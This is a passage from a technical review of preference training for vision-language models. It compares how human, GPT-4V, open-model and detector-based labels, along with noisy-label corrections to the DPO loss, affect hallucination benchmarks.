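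Zhao and colleagues tested the effect of style more directly in their work on HA-DPO. They trained MiniGPT-4 on their pairs of original and corrected descriptions, once with the pairs as first written and once after GPT-4 had rewritten both descriptions to match in style. The label on each pair stayed the same.

They measured fluency by dividing the number of distinct words in a description by the total number of words, and did the same for sequences of two to four words. A low value means that the model repeats itself.

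| $\beta$ in the DPO loss | Distinct words, original style | Distinct words, both rewritten | Distinct four-word sequences, original style | Distinct four-word sequences, both rewritten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 17.9% | 56.8% | 25.9% | 90.0% |
| 0.3 | 40.8% | 58.7% | 62.3% | 93.4% |
| 0.5 | 47.3% | 59.4% | 74.6% | 93.9% |
| 1.0 | 57.2% | 60.1% | 91.8% | 95.4% |

Before training, MiniGPT-4 had scores of 60.0% and 98.0%. At the lowest $\beta$, training on unmatched pairs made the model repeat words and sentences and left it unable to answer questions. A larger $\beta$ lets the model reach a low loss with smaller changes, which explains why the damage is smaller in the lower rows of the table.

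Rewriting didn't change the labels, so their accuracy can't explain the collapse. If anything, GPT-4's embellishments made the rewritten text less faithful. Zhao and colleagues compared only fluency with and without rewriting, so their experiment doesn't show how rewriting affects hallucination. A model can also learn to prefer GPT-4's style without collapsing, and a fluency score would not reveal that.

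Peng and colleagues tested rewriting on training sentences that already matched the model's style. Their method, SENTINEL, has the model being trained generate several candidates for the next sentence of a description, then pairs a candidate that mentions only objects in the image with one that mentions an invented object. Training on 8,600 such pairs lowered LLaVA 1.5 7B's response-level hallucination rate on Object HalBench from 52.7% to 4.3%. When GPT-4 rewrote both sentences in every pair, the rate was 4.8%.

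Half a point on this test is one or two responses, so rewriting made no detectable difference to object hallucination. But it lowered AMBER accuracy from 76.1% to 75.0% and the score on MM-Vet, a test of general ability, from 32.6 to 31.3. Peng and colleagues conclude that training data should keep the model's own style. Judging from their results, wording in another style seems to do little harm as long as both responses share it. In Yu and colleagues' experiment, where the preferred and rejected responses came from different writers, the loss was 15.6 points.

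The AMBER results from that experiment fit the same explanation. When the preferred responses were human corrections and the rejected ones came from LLaVA 1.5 7B, the trained model correctly answered "yes" to only 8% of all questions, by the formula above. The figure was the same for VLFeedback, whose pairs also usually combine responses from different writers. It was 19% when both responses came from LLaVA 1.5 7B and the open model chose between them.

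### The same corrections with and without prior fine-tuning

Yang, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models via DPO*, argue that accurate corrections are wasted if the model would almost never write them. Their reasoning starts from the objective behind DPO, which rewards preferred responses but penalizes distance from the reference model. The measure of distance is the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

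$$D_{\text{KL}}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) = \sum_y \pi_\theta(y\mid x)\,\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}$$

If the trained model gives a response some fixed probability, the divergence between the two models grows without limit as the reference model's probability for that response approaches zero. Yang and colleagues infer from this that DPO can never teach a preferred response to which the reference model gives almost no probability.

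This is true in the limit but applies less to real models, which give every response at least a tiny probability. If the reference model gives a response a probability of $10^{-30}$ and the trained model raises it to 0.01, the response adds only about 0.64 to the divergence. With a $\beta$ of 0.1, the penalty is 0.064, which a modest reward could outweigh.

Their point about the DPO gradient is more convincing. Suppose training raises the probability of a corrected response from $10^{-40}$ to $10^{-20}$ while the probability of the rejected response doesn't change. The log ratio of the corrected response is then 46, and at a $\beta$ of 0.1, DPO gives the pair a weight of only 0.01. The model therefore learns almost nothing more from the pair, even though it still has practically no chance of writing the corrected response.

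Their remedy is OPA-DPO (on-policy alignment). The model describes images, and GPT-4V corrects the descriptions with as few edits as possible. Ordinary fine-tuning then makes the corrected text more probable before DPO begins. Yang and colleagues compared OPA-DPO with DPO alone on the same data. The table gives response-level hallucination rates, first for Object HalBench and then for AMBER's descriptions.

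| Model | Training examples | Before training | Fine-tuning only | DPO only | Fine-tuning, then DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA 1.5 7B | 4,800 | 55.7% / 34.7% | 28.0% / 23.2% | 23.0% / 22.6% | 13.0% / 11.6% |
| LLaVA 1.5 7B | 2,400 | 55.7% / 34.7% | – | 34.7% / 26.8% | 18.7% / 15.1% |
| LLaVA 1.5 13B | 4,800 | 51.0% / 31.8% | 31.3% / 21.4% | 32.7% / 27.5% | 16.3% / 12.8% |
| LLaVA 1.5 13B | 2,400 | 51.0% / 31.8% | – | 38.3% / 25.6% | 24.7% / 15.7% |

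Adding the fine-tuning step lowered the hallucination rate on Object HalBench by 10 to 16 points with the same labels. The 7B model trained with 4,800 examples mentioned almost the same share of annotated objects in its AMBER descriptions with this step (47.9%) as without it (48.0%), so its improvement didn't come from describing less of the image.

But fine-tuning on corrected text helps even without DPO, so the benefit may not come from making the data on-policy. If fine-tuning and DPO worked independently and each removed a fixed proportion of the hallucinations, the Object HalBench rates with 4,800 examples would be 11.6% for the 7B model and 20.1% for the 13B model. The actual rates were 13.0%, which is worse than predicted, and 16.3%, which is better. On AMBER, the predicted rates were 15.1% and 18.5%, and the actual rates of 11.6% and 12.8% were clearly better. There is therefore some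 evidence that fine-tuning makes DPO more effective, but only on AMBER.

DPO can learn something from off-policy corrections. Yang and colleagues found that DPO alone barely changed the probability of 200 heavily corrected responses, yet the same training cut the 7B model's hallucination rate on Object HalBench from 55.7% to 23.0%. The model had evidently learned to avoid its own errors without learning to write GPT-4V's corrections.

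OPA-DPO is also poor evidence of what GPT-4V's labels can achieve by themselves. Its 4,800 examples come from the RLAIF-V data, and Yang and colleagues used the preferred responses, which an open model had chosen, as reference answers. GPT-4V saw these answers while it made corrections, and the model trained on them directly.

Yang and colleagues also point out that choosing between a model's own responses, as RLAIF-V does, can't correct an error that both responses share, like the wrong time given for the clock tower in RLHF-V. Correcting it requires either sampling more responses, so that at least one avoids the error, or having someone rewrite a response.

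### GPT-4V's ratings against human corrections

In a smaller comparison for *Silkie*, Li and colleagues trained Qwen-VL-Chat on RLHF-V's 1,400 human corrections and, separately, on pairs from 1,400 VLFeedback prompts. For each prompt, they paired the responses that GPT-4V had ranked highest and lowest.

Each label source helped with what its creators had designed it for. Human corrections raised the score on MMHal-Bench but lowered the scores on MM-Vet and on the cognition half of MME, a general benchmark whose tasks include coding and math problems. GPT-4V's labels raised the scores on MM-Vet and on the perception half of MME, and left the scores on MMHal-Bench and MME cognition about the same.

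Li and colleagues attribute the losses from training on human corrections to the narrow range of RLHF-V, which they say results from the time human annotation takes. Their explanation concerns the choice of prompts rather than the source of the labels. People can also label a broad dataset, as they did for MM-RLHF, which would be a fairer comparison for VLFeedback on tests of general ability.

The amount of training may also have contributed. Li and colleagues trained on the 1,400 pairs for 1,000 steps. If they used the same batch size as in their main experiments, 256 pairs, the model saw each pair about 180 times, compared with three times in the main experiments. That much repetition of one narrow task could easily harm other abilities, regardless of who supplied the labels.

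The two sets of pairs also differed in more than their labels. The two responses in an RLHF-V pair are nearly identical outside the corrected segments, while the best and worst of the four responses to a VLFeedback prompt usually come from different models. If all 12 models in the pool were equally likely to be drawn, GPT-4V wrote one of the four responses for about a third of the prompts. Its responses would often have been the preferred ones.

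Two other experiments in *Silkie* replace real labels with fixed rules. One always labels the longest response as better, and the other always picks GPT-4V's own response, whatever rating it received.

| Training of Qwen-VL-Chat | MME perception | MME cognition | MMHal-Bench | MM-Vet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1440.5 | 362.5 | 2.89 | 45.7 |
| Longest response preferred | 1393.8 | 355.4 | 2.59 | 44.5 |
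| GPT-4V's response preferred | 1460.9 | 353.6 | 2.81 | 45.9 |
| GPT-4V's ratings (Silkie) | 1539.6 | 397.1 | 3.02 | 49.9 |

Training the model to prefer long responses made it worse on all four measures, so a bias toward length in GPT-4V's ratings can't explain Silkie's gains. GPT-4V's own responses had by far the highest average rating in the pool, so a rule that always prefers them should agree with GPT-4V's ratings on most pairs. But training with that rule produced almost none of Silkie's improvement.

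A rule that always prefers GPT-4V's response can therefore be right most of the time and still teach the model little, presumably because GPT-4V's style identifies the preferred response in every pair. The comparison is imperfect because these pairs could only come from prompts with a GPT-4V response, which left less data and no pairs comparing two open models.

The table provides little evidence about hallucination specifically. MMHal-Bench scores run from 0 to 6. If their standard deviation is around 2, the standard error of a model's average is about 0.2, larger than Silkie's gain of 0.13.

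### An open judge against a reward model trained on human choices

Comparing judges on responses from the model in training avoids many of these problems. In *LLaVA-Critic*, Xiong, Wang and colleagues (2024) made this comparison between an open judge of the same name and the reward model from LLaVA-RLHF, which was trained on crowdworkers' choices. In each round, the VLM writes several responses to a prompt, and LLaVA-Critic compares every pair in both orders. A response's total is the sum of its scores against the others minus the sum of their scores against it. The responses with the highest and lowest totals become the training pair.

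Xiong and colleagues report that feedback from LLaVA-Critic produced better models than feedback from the reward model. This favors open judges, but it doesn't show that machine labels are better than human ones, because LLaVA-Critic itself learned from 9,400 human choices from LLaVA-RLHF and 5,700 human corrections from RLHF-V, along with 25,000 pairs rated by GPT-4V. GPT-4o supplied scores for another 73,000 examples and wrote the reasons for the preferences.

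The open judge thus had much of the same human data as its competitor, plus a great deal of data from proprietary models. The crowdworkers had prioritized hallucination, but the open judge's judgments cover general quality across many tasks, so a model that is better by that standard does not necessarily hallucinate less.

Even with identical responses, the comparison would test the judgments of two models, not those of the crowdworkers. A reward model makes errors that the people who labeled its training data might not have made.

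### Object detectors and mixed data

Peng and colleagues labeled the pairs for SENTINEL with a parser and two open object detectors, without using people or a VLM. The parser extracts the objects from each sentence, and the detectors look for them in the image. If neither detector finds an object, the sentence counts as hallucinated. If only one finds it, Peng and colleagues treat the object as uncertain and ignore it.

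They also trained models using only one detector, counting any object it missed as hallucinated. Using two detectors led to clearly lower hallucination rates than using either one alone. The VLM generated the candidate sentences in the same way in all cases, so this is also fairly clean evidence that more accurate labels help. Part of the benefit may come from leaving out uncertain cases, which isn't possible with a single detector.

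SENTINEL's 4.3% rate on Object HalBench probably overstates its general effect, because its detectors check only whether objects exist and the benchmark measures only that. A labeler that also checks colors, counts and relations might lead to better results on a broader test but worse results on this one.

The text before the labeled sentence also had a large effect, even when the labeling method stayed the same. Peng and colleagues' standard method adds only sentences without hallucinations to the description before sampling the next candidates. When they let the model continue from its ordinary output instead, the trained model's hallucination rate doubled to 8.6%, and when they continued from a hallucinated sentence, it was 14.3%.

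In experiments that combined label sources, Yu and colleagues added HA-DPO's data or RLHF-V's human corrections to their own pairs, and each addition further lowered the hallucination rate on Object HalBench. Data that works poorly alone can evidently still add something that the open model's labels lack. For example, human corrections can remove errors that appear in all of a model's own responses.

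Peng and colleagues added 6,000 of their pairs to HA-DPO's data. The response-level hallucination rate fell from 37.0% with HA-DPO's data alone to 8.0% with the combined data. AMBER accuracy rose from 74.2% to 76.6%, and the MM-Vet score rose from 30.6 to 33.5.

The mixture did not beat SENTINEL's pairs alone on Object HalBench, where the full set of 8,600 pairs had reached 4.3%, so that comparison does not support their claim that the two kinds of data complement each other. On MM-Vet the mixture scored slightly higher, 33.5 to 32.6. SENTINEL's pairs probably account for nearly all of the reduction in hallucination, while HA-DPO's data may have helped a little with general ability.

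### Which differences come from label accuracy

The effect of label accuracy is clearest where the same model wrote the responses and only the judging changed. Hallucination fell when claims were scored instead of whole responses, when the 34B labeler replaced the 12B one, and when two detectors were used instead of one. Changing the scoring rule also reduced it, though response length may have affected that result. Each of these changes also altered which pairs remained after ties or uncertain cases were removed, so label accuracy may not explain the whole reduction.

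The responses explain the gap between human corrections and open-model labels on RLHF-V's prompts. The more accurate pairs gave the worse model there, so label accuracy can't explain the gap. The responses, or the text around them, also explain the collapse of MiniGPT-4 and the effect of context in SENTINEL. OPA-DPO's improvement didn't come from better labels either, and extra fine-tuning may explain much of it.

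These effects are similar in size. Replacing the 12B labeler with the 34B one improved the Object HalBench result by 12.4 points, and keeping the model's own preferred responses instead of human corrections improved it by 15.6. A project with accurate labels on badly matched pairs can therefore do worse than one with a weaker labeler and better-matched pairs. OmniLMM's result against VLFeedback may be an example.

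The comparisons between GPT-4V, people and open models all changed the responses, the criterion or both, as well as the labeler. None had all three label the same pairs and then trained a model on each set of labels. The advantage of RLAIF-V's data over VLFeedback and RLHF-V therefore comes from the whole procedure, and the experiments can't show how much of it would remain if GPT-4V or careful annotators judged the same claims.

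## What wrong labels do to preference training

Researchers can isolate the effect of a few percentage points of label accuracy through theory or through experiments that keep the same pairs and deliberately flip some of their labels.

### The DPO optimum under random flips

Take a pair in which one response really is better, and suppose that each label on it is wrong with probability $e$, independently of any other label. Let $m$ be the margin by which training has come to favor the better response, which is $\beta$ times the difference between the two log ratios. The average DPO loss is then

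$$L(m) = -(1-e)\log\sigma(m) - e\log\sigma(-m)$$

Its derivative is $\sigma(m) - (1-e)$, so the loss is lowest where $\sigma(m) = 1-e$, which gives

$$m^* = \ln\frac{1-e}{e}$$

The optimal margin is 3.37 if one label in 30 is wrong, 2.20 if one in 10 is wrong, and 0.69 if one in three is wrong. If no labels are wrong, the loss keeps falling as the margin grows, so there is no finite optimum.

In *Unbiased Alignment for Large Language Models with Noisy Preferences*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) derived a more general formula that also covers pairs on which people disagree. They checked it by training a toy model on a single pair with 20% or 40% of its labels flipped. The model's probability for the correct preference settled close to 80% and 60% respectively, as the formula predicts.

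Even with a third of the labels wrong, the ideal result of DPO would strongly favor the faithful response. The margin would be 0.69, which at a $\beta$ of 0.1 means that the odds of the better response against the worse one have risen about a thousandfold.

Real training falls short of this ideal because a pair normally has only one label. If that label is wrong, no correct labels on the same pair offset it, and a large model can memorize it. Repeating the data makes memorization easier, and Yu and colleagues go through the data four times in each round. Wrong labels average out only if the model learns a general pattern, so that many correct labels on other pairs with invented benches can outweigh a wrong label on this one.

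### How many clean labels a noisy set is worth

A simple argument shows how much more data random flips require. Count a label as +1 if it favors the better response and −1 if it favors the worse one. Clean labels average 1, and labels with a flip rate of $e$ average $1-2e$. The signal is weaker by that factor, while the random variation between pairs stays about the same. Random variation in an average shrinks with the square root of the number of labels, so $n$ noisy labels are worth about

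$$n_{\text{clean}} \approx (1-2e)^2\, n$$

By this rule, 1,000 labels with 10% flipped are equivalent to about 640 clean ones. The same gain in accuracy helps more when the labels are poor. Lowering the flip rate from 10% to 5% is equivalent to adding about 27% more data, while lowering it from 40% to 35% is equivalent to adding 125% more.

Two theoretical studies of text models support the rule. *Provably Robust DPO* (Ray Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan, 2024) proves an upper limit on the error of a noise-corrected version of DPO. The limit is proportional to $1/(1-2e)$ and inversely proportional to the square root of the number of pairs. *How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?* (Im and Li, 2025) studies several losses, including ordinary DPO, over a limited number of training steps. It finds that when the preferences are hard to tell apart, the number of examples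 needed to stay accurate grows at least as fast as $1/(1-2e)^2$.

Both results assume that flips are random and that fewer than half of the labels are wrong. Ray Chowdhury and colleagues also assume that the flip rate is known and the same for every pair. Their conclusions about the trained model's quality further require a simplified model with fixed internal features and a starting model whose responses cover those features well. The rule compares limits on the error rather than the errors themselves, so it is a rough guide and can't predict the results for a particular VLM.

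Pair agreement also counts ties as correct, so subtracting it from 100% does not give the $e$ in these formulas. For LLaVA-NeXT 34B, which has 96.7% agreement, the subtraction would give a flip rate of 3.3%, making 1,000 of its labels worth about 870 clean ones. If a third of its pairs were ties, the flip rate on the others would be 5%, and the labels on the ties would be arbitrary.

If the flip rate differs between pairs, Im and Li expect their result to hold for the average rate. If ties count as pairs with a 50% flip rate, the average for the 34B labeler would be 20%, and 1,000 of its labels would be worth only about 360 correct ones. With the same share of ties, 1,000 labels from OmniLMM 12B would be worth about 220, so the 34B labels would be worth about 1.65 times as much. The tie rate is a guess, so these figures only illustrate how much ties matter.

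### Losses that allow for wrong labels

Researchers have changed the DPO loss to take wrong labels into account. Let $\mathcal{L}(y_w, y_l)$ be the DPO loss on a pair as labeled, $\mathcal{L}(y_l, y_w)$ the loss with the label reversed, and $\varepsilon$ an assumed flip rate. Conservative DPO (cDPO), which Eric Mitchell, one of DPO's developers, proposed in 2023, mixes the two:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{cDPO}} = (1-\varepsilon)\,\mathcal{L}(y_w, y_l) + \varepsilon\,\mathcal{L}(y_l, y_w)$$

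This is a form of label smoothing, which treats every label as probably rather than certainly correct. With $\varepsilon$ at 10%, the loss on a pair is lowest at a margin of 2.20 in favor of the labeled response, which limits how far any one label can move the model, even if the label is wrong and the model memorizes it. But cDPO doesn't undo the effect of the flips. If 10% of the labels are wrong, the best margin falls to 1.52, which is lower than with ordinary DPO.

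Robust DPO (rDPO), from Ray Chowdhury and colleagues, subtracts the reversed loss instead of adding it:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{rDPO}} = \frac{(1-\varepsilon)\,\mathcal{L}(y_w, y_l) - \varepsilon\,\mathcal{L}(y_l, y_w)}{1-2\varepsilon}$$

If $\varepsilon$ matches the true flip rate, the average of this loss over random flips equals the ordinary DPO loss on clean labels.

The table below gives an example for a pair on which the model already favors the faithful response by a margin of 2, with true and assumed flip rates of 10%. A weight is how strongly a label pushes the model toward the response marked as preferred. The last column averages over correct and wrong labels.

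| Loss | Weight of a correct label | Weight of a wrong label | Average push toward the faithful response |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, no wrong labels | 0.12 | – | 0.12 |
| DPO | 0.12 | 0.88 | 0.02 |
| cDPO | 0.02 | 0.78 | −0.06 |
| rDPO | 0.24 | 1.01 | 0.12 |

With cDPO, the average push is negative because a margin of 2 is above cDPO's optimum of 1.52. With rDPO, the average push is the same as with clean labels, but each wrong label pushes harder in the wrong direction than it does under ordinary DPO. rDPO's weight also never drops below 0.125 at this setting, so training keeps pushing on pairs the model has already learned, including any wrong labels it has memorized. In practice the flip rate is also unknown, and Ray Chowdhury and colleagues recommend choosing $\varepsilon$ by cross-validation.

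Wang and colleagues propose another loss, unbiased DPO (UDPO). If $\Delta$ is the margin in favor of the labeled response and $a = \varepsilon/(1-\varepsilon)$, it is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{UDPO}} = -\log\frac{e^{\Delta}+a}{e^{\Delta}+1}$$

Apart from a constant, this is the likelihood loss for randomly flipped labels. Ray Chowdhury and colleagues considered this loss but moved on to rDPO because the likelihood loss differs, on average, from the clean DPO loss. Wang and colleagues prove that the optimum of the likelihood loss is still the same as with clean labels, even if $\varepsilon$ is set too high. This is a practical advantage over rDPO, which needs an accurate $\varepsilon$.

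UDPO gives little weight to labels that strongly contradict the model. This works well when the model is right and the label is wrong. But if a VLM confidently reports a bench that isn't there, the labels that could correct it will also strongly contradict it, and UDPO would largely discard them. *PLC-DPO* (2026), a method for text models, carries a similar risk. It estimates whether each label is correct, flipped or attached to a tie, then reinforces, reverses or neutralizes it. Handling ties separately is an improvement, but each decision relies on the margin of the model being trained, so a confident hallucination could lead the method to reverse a correct label.

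### Experiments with deliberately flipped labels

*Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models* (Gao, Alon and Metzler, 2024) reports the standard early experiment. They trained T5-Large, a text model with 770 million parameters, to summarize Reddit posts and to answer in dialogues. The model wrote eight responses to each prompt, and they grouped these at random into four pairs. They treated the scores of a much larger reward model as the truth, so they knew which labels were wrong.

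They then made between 5% and 50% of the labels wrong by flipping labels at random, by making flips more likely when two responses had similar scores, or by adding random errors to the scores. After DPO training, they measured how often the reward model preferred the trained model's response to the original model's.

Below a flip rate of 30%, each 10-point increase in wrong labels lowered this win rate by less than 10 points. Above 40%, the same increase lowered it by 20 to 30 points. Training still helped slightly with 45% of the labels wrong, but was harmful at 50%. The three kinds of error did similar damage at equal rates.

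These results fit the effective-sample rule fairly well. A flip rate of 10% removes about a third of the data's value, which does little harm if there is more than enough data. As the flip rate rises from 40% to 50%, the remaining value drops from 4% to zero.

Stronger regularization, through either a higher $\beta$ or more dropout (randomly switching off parts of the network during training), didn't make up for wrong labels and sometimes made the results worse. Discarding pairs with low-confidence labels helped with some kinds of error.

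Ray Chowdhury and colleagues tested a more extreme case. They trained GPT-2 Large to continue film reviews in a positive tone, using 10,000 pairs with clearly different scores, and flipped 40% of the labels. DPO with clean labels reached an average score of 0.99. With the flipped labels, ordinary DPO reached 0.88, cDPO 0.83 and rDPO 0.99. By the rule above, the flipped data was worth only 400 clean pairs. rDPO probably succeeded with so little data mostly because the task is easy, since a positive tone is a single, obvious feature.

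Wang and colleagues trained two newer text models, Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen3 1.7B, on one dataset of dialogues and one of summaries. They flipped a further 0%, 20% or 40% of the labels, then used GPT-5 to compare the trained models' responses with those from before preference training. The table gives the trained models' win rate, averaged over both models and both datasets.

| Loss | No added flips | 20% added | 40% added |
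|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 76.7% | 69.7% | 59.7% |
| cDPO | 73.7% | 68.0% | 59.8% |
| rDPO | 84.3% | 79.5% | 75.0% |
| UDPO | 86.3% | 85.0% | 76.8% |

The data in the first column already contains wrong labels. Im and Li cite an estimate that 25% to 30% of the labels in the collection the dialogues come from are wrong. If the original rate is 25%, flipping 40% of the labels raises it to 45%. At that level, DPO still won 69.8% of the dialogue comparisons with Llama and 58.2% with Qwen, which agrees with the finding that training can help even when nearly half of the labels are wrong.

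The losses that correct for flips did better than DPO even without added flips. Errors already in the labels could explain this, but the losses may also improve training in other ways. Smoothing the labels brought almost no benefit. *When Human Preferences Flip* (2025) is somewhat more favorable to smoothing. In its tests, the probability of a flip depended on the item, and both cDPO and rDPO were more robust to flips than ordinary DPO.

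How much wrong labels harm a model also depends on how easily it can distinguish the preferences. Im and Li trained Llama 3.1 8B on statements about AI behavior, flipping between 0% and 50% of the labels. Accuracy stayed high up to a large flip rate for statements where the model's internal representations of the two sides were far apart. For a topic where they were closer together, accuracy fell almost steadily as the flip rate rose.

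This could make accuracy especially important for RLAIF-V, whose pairs are probably harder to separate than VLFeedback's.

All of these experiments used text-only models. No one seems to have run a comparable experiment on VLMs, flipping a known share of the labels and measuring the effect on hallucination. According to *Modality-Balancing Preference Optimization of Large Multimodal Models by Adversarial Negative Mining* (2025), noise injection in multimodal preference work means deliberately adding errors to the rejected responses. Those errors make the correct label more certain, so such studies don't measure the effect of wrong labels.

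Some VLM projects filter their preference pairs. *Beyond Seeing* (2026) has Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and GPT-4o-mini check each pair for LLaVA 1.5 7B, and keeps the pair if either judge approves. This keeps good pairs that one judge wrongly rejects, but it also accepts more bad ones than requiring both judges to approve. If each judge independently approved 10% of the bad pairs, 19% would pass, compared with 1% if both had to approve. The project changes more than one judging stage, so its training results don't isolate the effect of the flip rate.

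### Systematic errors

The effective-sample rule doesn't apply to errors that follow a pattern. Suppose two labelers are each right on 95% of the pairs. One makes its errors at random, while the other is always wrong about one kind of object, which decides 5% of the pairs. Both produce about 50 wrong labels in 1,000 pairs and about 500 in 10,000. The additional pairs from the first labeler help the model learn the correct rule despite the errors, but those from the second include about 450 more examples of the wrong rule.

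The formula for the optimal margin also applies to each kind of pair separately. The margin is positive for kinds where fewer than half of the labels are wrong and negative where more than half are. A model can therefore learn the wrong preference for one kind of object even if the dataset's overall flip rate is low.

The corrected losses can't fix this. With $\varepsilon$ set to the overall rate of 5%, rDPO would push slightly harder than DPO in the wrong direction on the affected pairs. Wang and colleagues allow the flip rate to vary between pairs, but their proof requires it to stay below one half for every pair. Gao and colleagues test only errors that depend on chance or on how close two scores are, not errors that consistently favor a particular type of false statement.

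*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025), a study of text preference data, suggests that models do learn such patterns. It exaggerates one feature of a response at a time, for example by adding redundant phrases to a concise answer. On average, these features correlated at 0.36 with the preferences of trained models, but at −0.12 with those of people. It proposes adding pairs in which the exaggerated response is the rejected one, though this works only for biases that someone has already noticed.

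The effect of a systematic error depends on how the labeler turns its judgments into a preference. Under RLAIF-V's counting rule, a false claim that the labeler always accepts does not affect the score. The preference then depends on the other claims, so training neither rewards nor discourages the hallucination directly, and it may persist. When GPT-4V rates whole responses, it can give extra points for the false detail, as it did for the cows' ear tags in VLFeedback, and training then reinforces the hallucination.

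The counting rule has a different weakness, which appears when the labeler rejects true claims that seem unlikely. For example, if a photograph shows a bed in a kitchen and the labeler rejects the bed because kitchens seldom contain one, a response that mentions the bed will lose to an otherwise identical response that leaves it out. Both responses are faithful, so human checkers would see a tie and accept the label. Pair agreement could stay at 100% while the model learns not to mention unusual objects.

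It is worse if the other response calls the bed a sofa and the labeler accepts that. The label then favors a hallucination, and a labeler with the same bias about kitchens will repeat the error on similar images. Adding labels from a source that makes different errors, such as human corrections, could help.

### Models that label their own responses

A labeler is most likely to share the writer's errors when a model labels its own responses, as OmniLMM 12B did. *Mitigating Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models by Self-Injecting Hallucinations* (2025) lists several known causes of hallucination. Models tend to add objects that often appear alongside those in the image, to write what sounds plausible even if the image doesn't show it, and to make more errors at certain positions in a response. If all these causes affected labeling in the same way as writing, self-labeling would leave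 most hallucinations uncorrected.

The main counterargument is that checking one claim is easier than writing a faithful description. Yu and colleagues split responses into claims because long responses are hard to judge, but long responses are also hard to write without errors. A model writing one has to stay faithful over many sentences, and each sentence makes certain continuations more likely. The labeler in RLAIF-V answers the question about each claim separately, so its answer can't depend on the preceding sentences or on the claim's position in the response.

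Asking a separate question helps less with the other causes. If a street scene makes a bench seem likely to the model, a bench will still seem likely when the model is asked "Is the woman sitting on a bench?" The question also mentions a bench, and some VLMs strongly tend to answer "yes".

OmniLMM's scores before preference training don't settle whether checking claims is easier for it than making accurate ones. It answered 86.5% of AMBER's yes/no questions correctly, while people found hallucinations in 52.7% of its responses on MHumanEval. The second figure includes every response with at least one false claim. A response with ten independent claims, each true 93% of the time, would contain a hallucination about as often. AMBER's questions may also be harder than typical claims in a description.

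The usefulness of the labels depends on whether the model rejects its own false claims more often than its true ones, not on average accuracy. Suppose half of its false claims come from the influence of earlier sentences, and it rejects 80% of these when asked about them separately. The other half come from misreading the image, and it rejects none of them. The model would still reject 40% of its false claims, and its labels could be useful if it seldom rejected true ones. Training would then reduce the errors that come from earlier text but not the misreadings. Further rounds wouldn't change this, because the labeler stays the same.

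OmniLMM hallucinated much less after training on its own labels, so as a labeler it must have caught some of the errors it made as a writer. *Aligning with Your Own Voice* (2026) uses a more recent method that relies on a model's own feedback, and it also leaves many errors. The trained 7B model hallucinated in 12.2% of its descriptions on Object HalBench but in 53% of its answers on MMHal-Bench. The two tests differ in difficulty and scoring, but the gap would also fit a model that can check for common objects more reliably than for counts or spatial relations.

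Outside information can break the link between the two sets of errors. SIMA, another self-labeling method, has the model rank its own responses with the help of reference answers. *Mitigating Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models by Self-Injecting Hallucinations* notes that the need for these references limits how far the method can scale. A cheaper first step would be to measure the problem by having people mark the false claims in a model's responses, then comparing how often that model and an unrelated one reject those claims.

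## Published benchmark results grouped by label source

Released models trained on these labels include Silkie, RLHF-V and two versions of RLAIF-V. Their final scores depend partly on the VLMs they started from, so comparing each model with its own base model is fairer than ranking them by final score.

### Released models and their base models

The table gives response-level hallucination rates before and after preference training. Most come from the main results in *RLAIF-V* by Yu and colleagues, which lists the released models side by side. The scores for Muffin and the first LLaVA model come from *RLHF-V*, an earlier paper also by Yu and colleagues.

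| Model | Labels | Base model | Object HalBench | Relative reduction | MHumanEval | Relative reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Silkie | GPT-4V | Qwen-VL-Chat | 40.4% → 27.1% | 33% | 61.0% → 54.1% | 11% |
| HA-DPO | GPT-4 with human annotations | LLaVA 1.5 7B | 54.5% → 39.9% | 27% | 67.1% → 53.4% | 20% |
| LLaVA-RLHF | Human choices | First LLaVA (stand-in) | 63.0% → 38.1% | 40% | 80.8% → 72.6% | 10% |
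| RLHF-V | Human corrections | Muffin | 50.5% → 12.2% | 76% | 74.7% → 55.5% | 26% |
| RLAIF-V 7B | LLaVA-NeXT 34B | LLaVA 1.5 7B | 54.5% → 10.5% | 81% | 67.1% → 44.5% | 34% |
| RLAIF-V 12B | OmniLMM 12B itself | OmniLMM 12B | 19.4% → 4.5% | 77% | 52.7% → 35.6% | 32% |

The LLaVA-RLHF row needs the most caution. Neither paper reports results for Sun and colleagues' model before preference training, so the table uses the first LLaVA model as the baseline. LLaVA-RLHF has a stronger language model than this baseline, which probably accounts for part of the improvement.

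The models trained on open-model labels improved most on both tests, but the evidence is much stronger for Object HalBench. RLAIF-V 7B and HA-DPO started from the same model, and the 29-point gap between them on Object HalBench is far too large to be due to chance. On MHumanEval, where people judge the responses, the gap is 13 responses out of 146, or about 1.5 standard errors. Silkie improved on its base model by 10 responses on MHumanEval, so its true improvement could be close to zero.

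All six models improved more on Object HalBench, which counts only common objects. The human judgments in *RLHF-V* give an idea of how much this leaves out. People found a hallucination in 43 of Muffin's 50 image descriptions and 31 of RLHF-V's. RLHF-V's rate was therefore 62%, compared with 12.2% on Object HalBench. These counts were calculated by subtracting the results for the 96 MMHal-Bench answers, which people also judged separately, from the MHumanEval totals.

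The labels also account for only part of RLHF-V's improvement. Before using the human corrections, Yu and colleagues fine-tuned Muffin on VQAv2, a dataset of short questions about images with human answers. This step alone lowered the MHumanEval rate from 74.7% to 65.1%, half of the total drop. It mostly reduced errors in numbers, while errors about objects and positions fell only after training on the corrections.

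The 34.8% reduction in hallucination reported in the abstract of *RLHF-V* covers only errors about objects, which fell from 33.6% to 21.9% of responses on MHumanEval. The reduction for all kinds of hallucination together was 26%.

### Differences other than the labels

The same labels can affect base models very differently. In *RLHF-V*, Yu and colleagues also trained the original LLaVA on their human corrections, and its hallucination rate fell by only 5.9% in relative terms.

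HA-DPO results show a similar difference between two sizes of LLaVA 1.5, which Fu, Xie and colleagues (2024) tested in *Mitigating Hallucination in Multimodal Large Language Model via Hallucination-targeted Direct Preference Optimization*. On the 7B model, the share of captions with a hallucinated object (CHAIR<sub>s</sub>) fell from 51.2% to 37.2%. On the 13B model, it fell only from 48.0% to 46.0%. They trained the 13B HA-DPO model themselves because none had been released, so differences in training may have contributed to the smaller drop.

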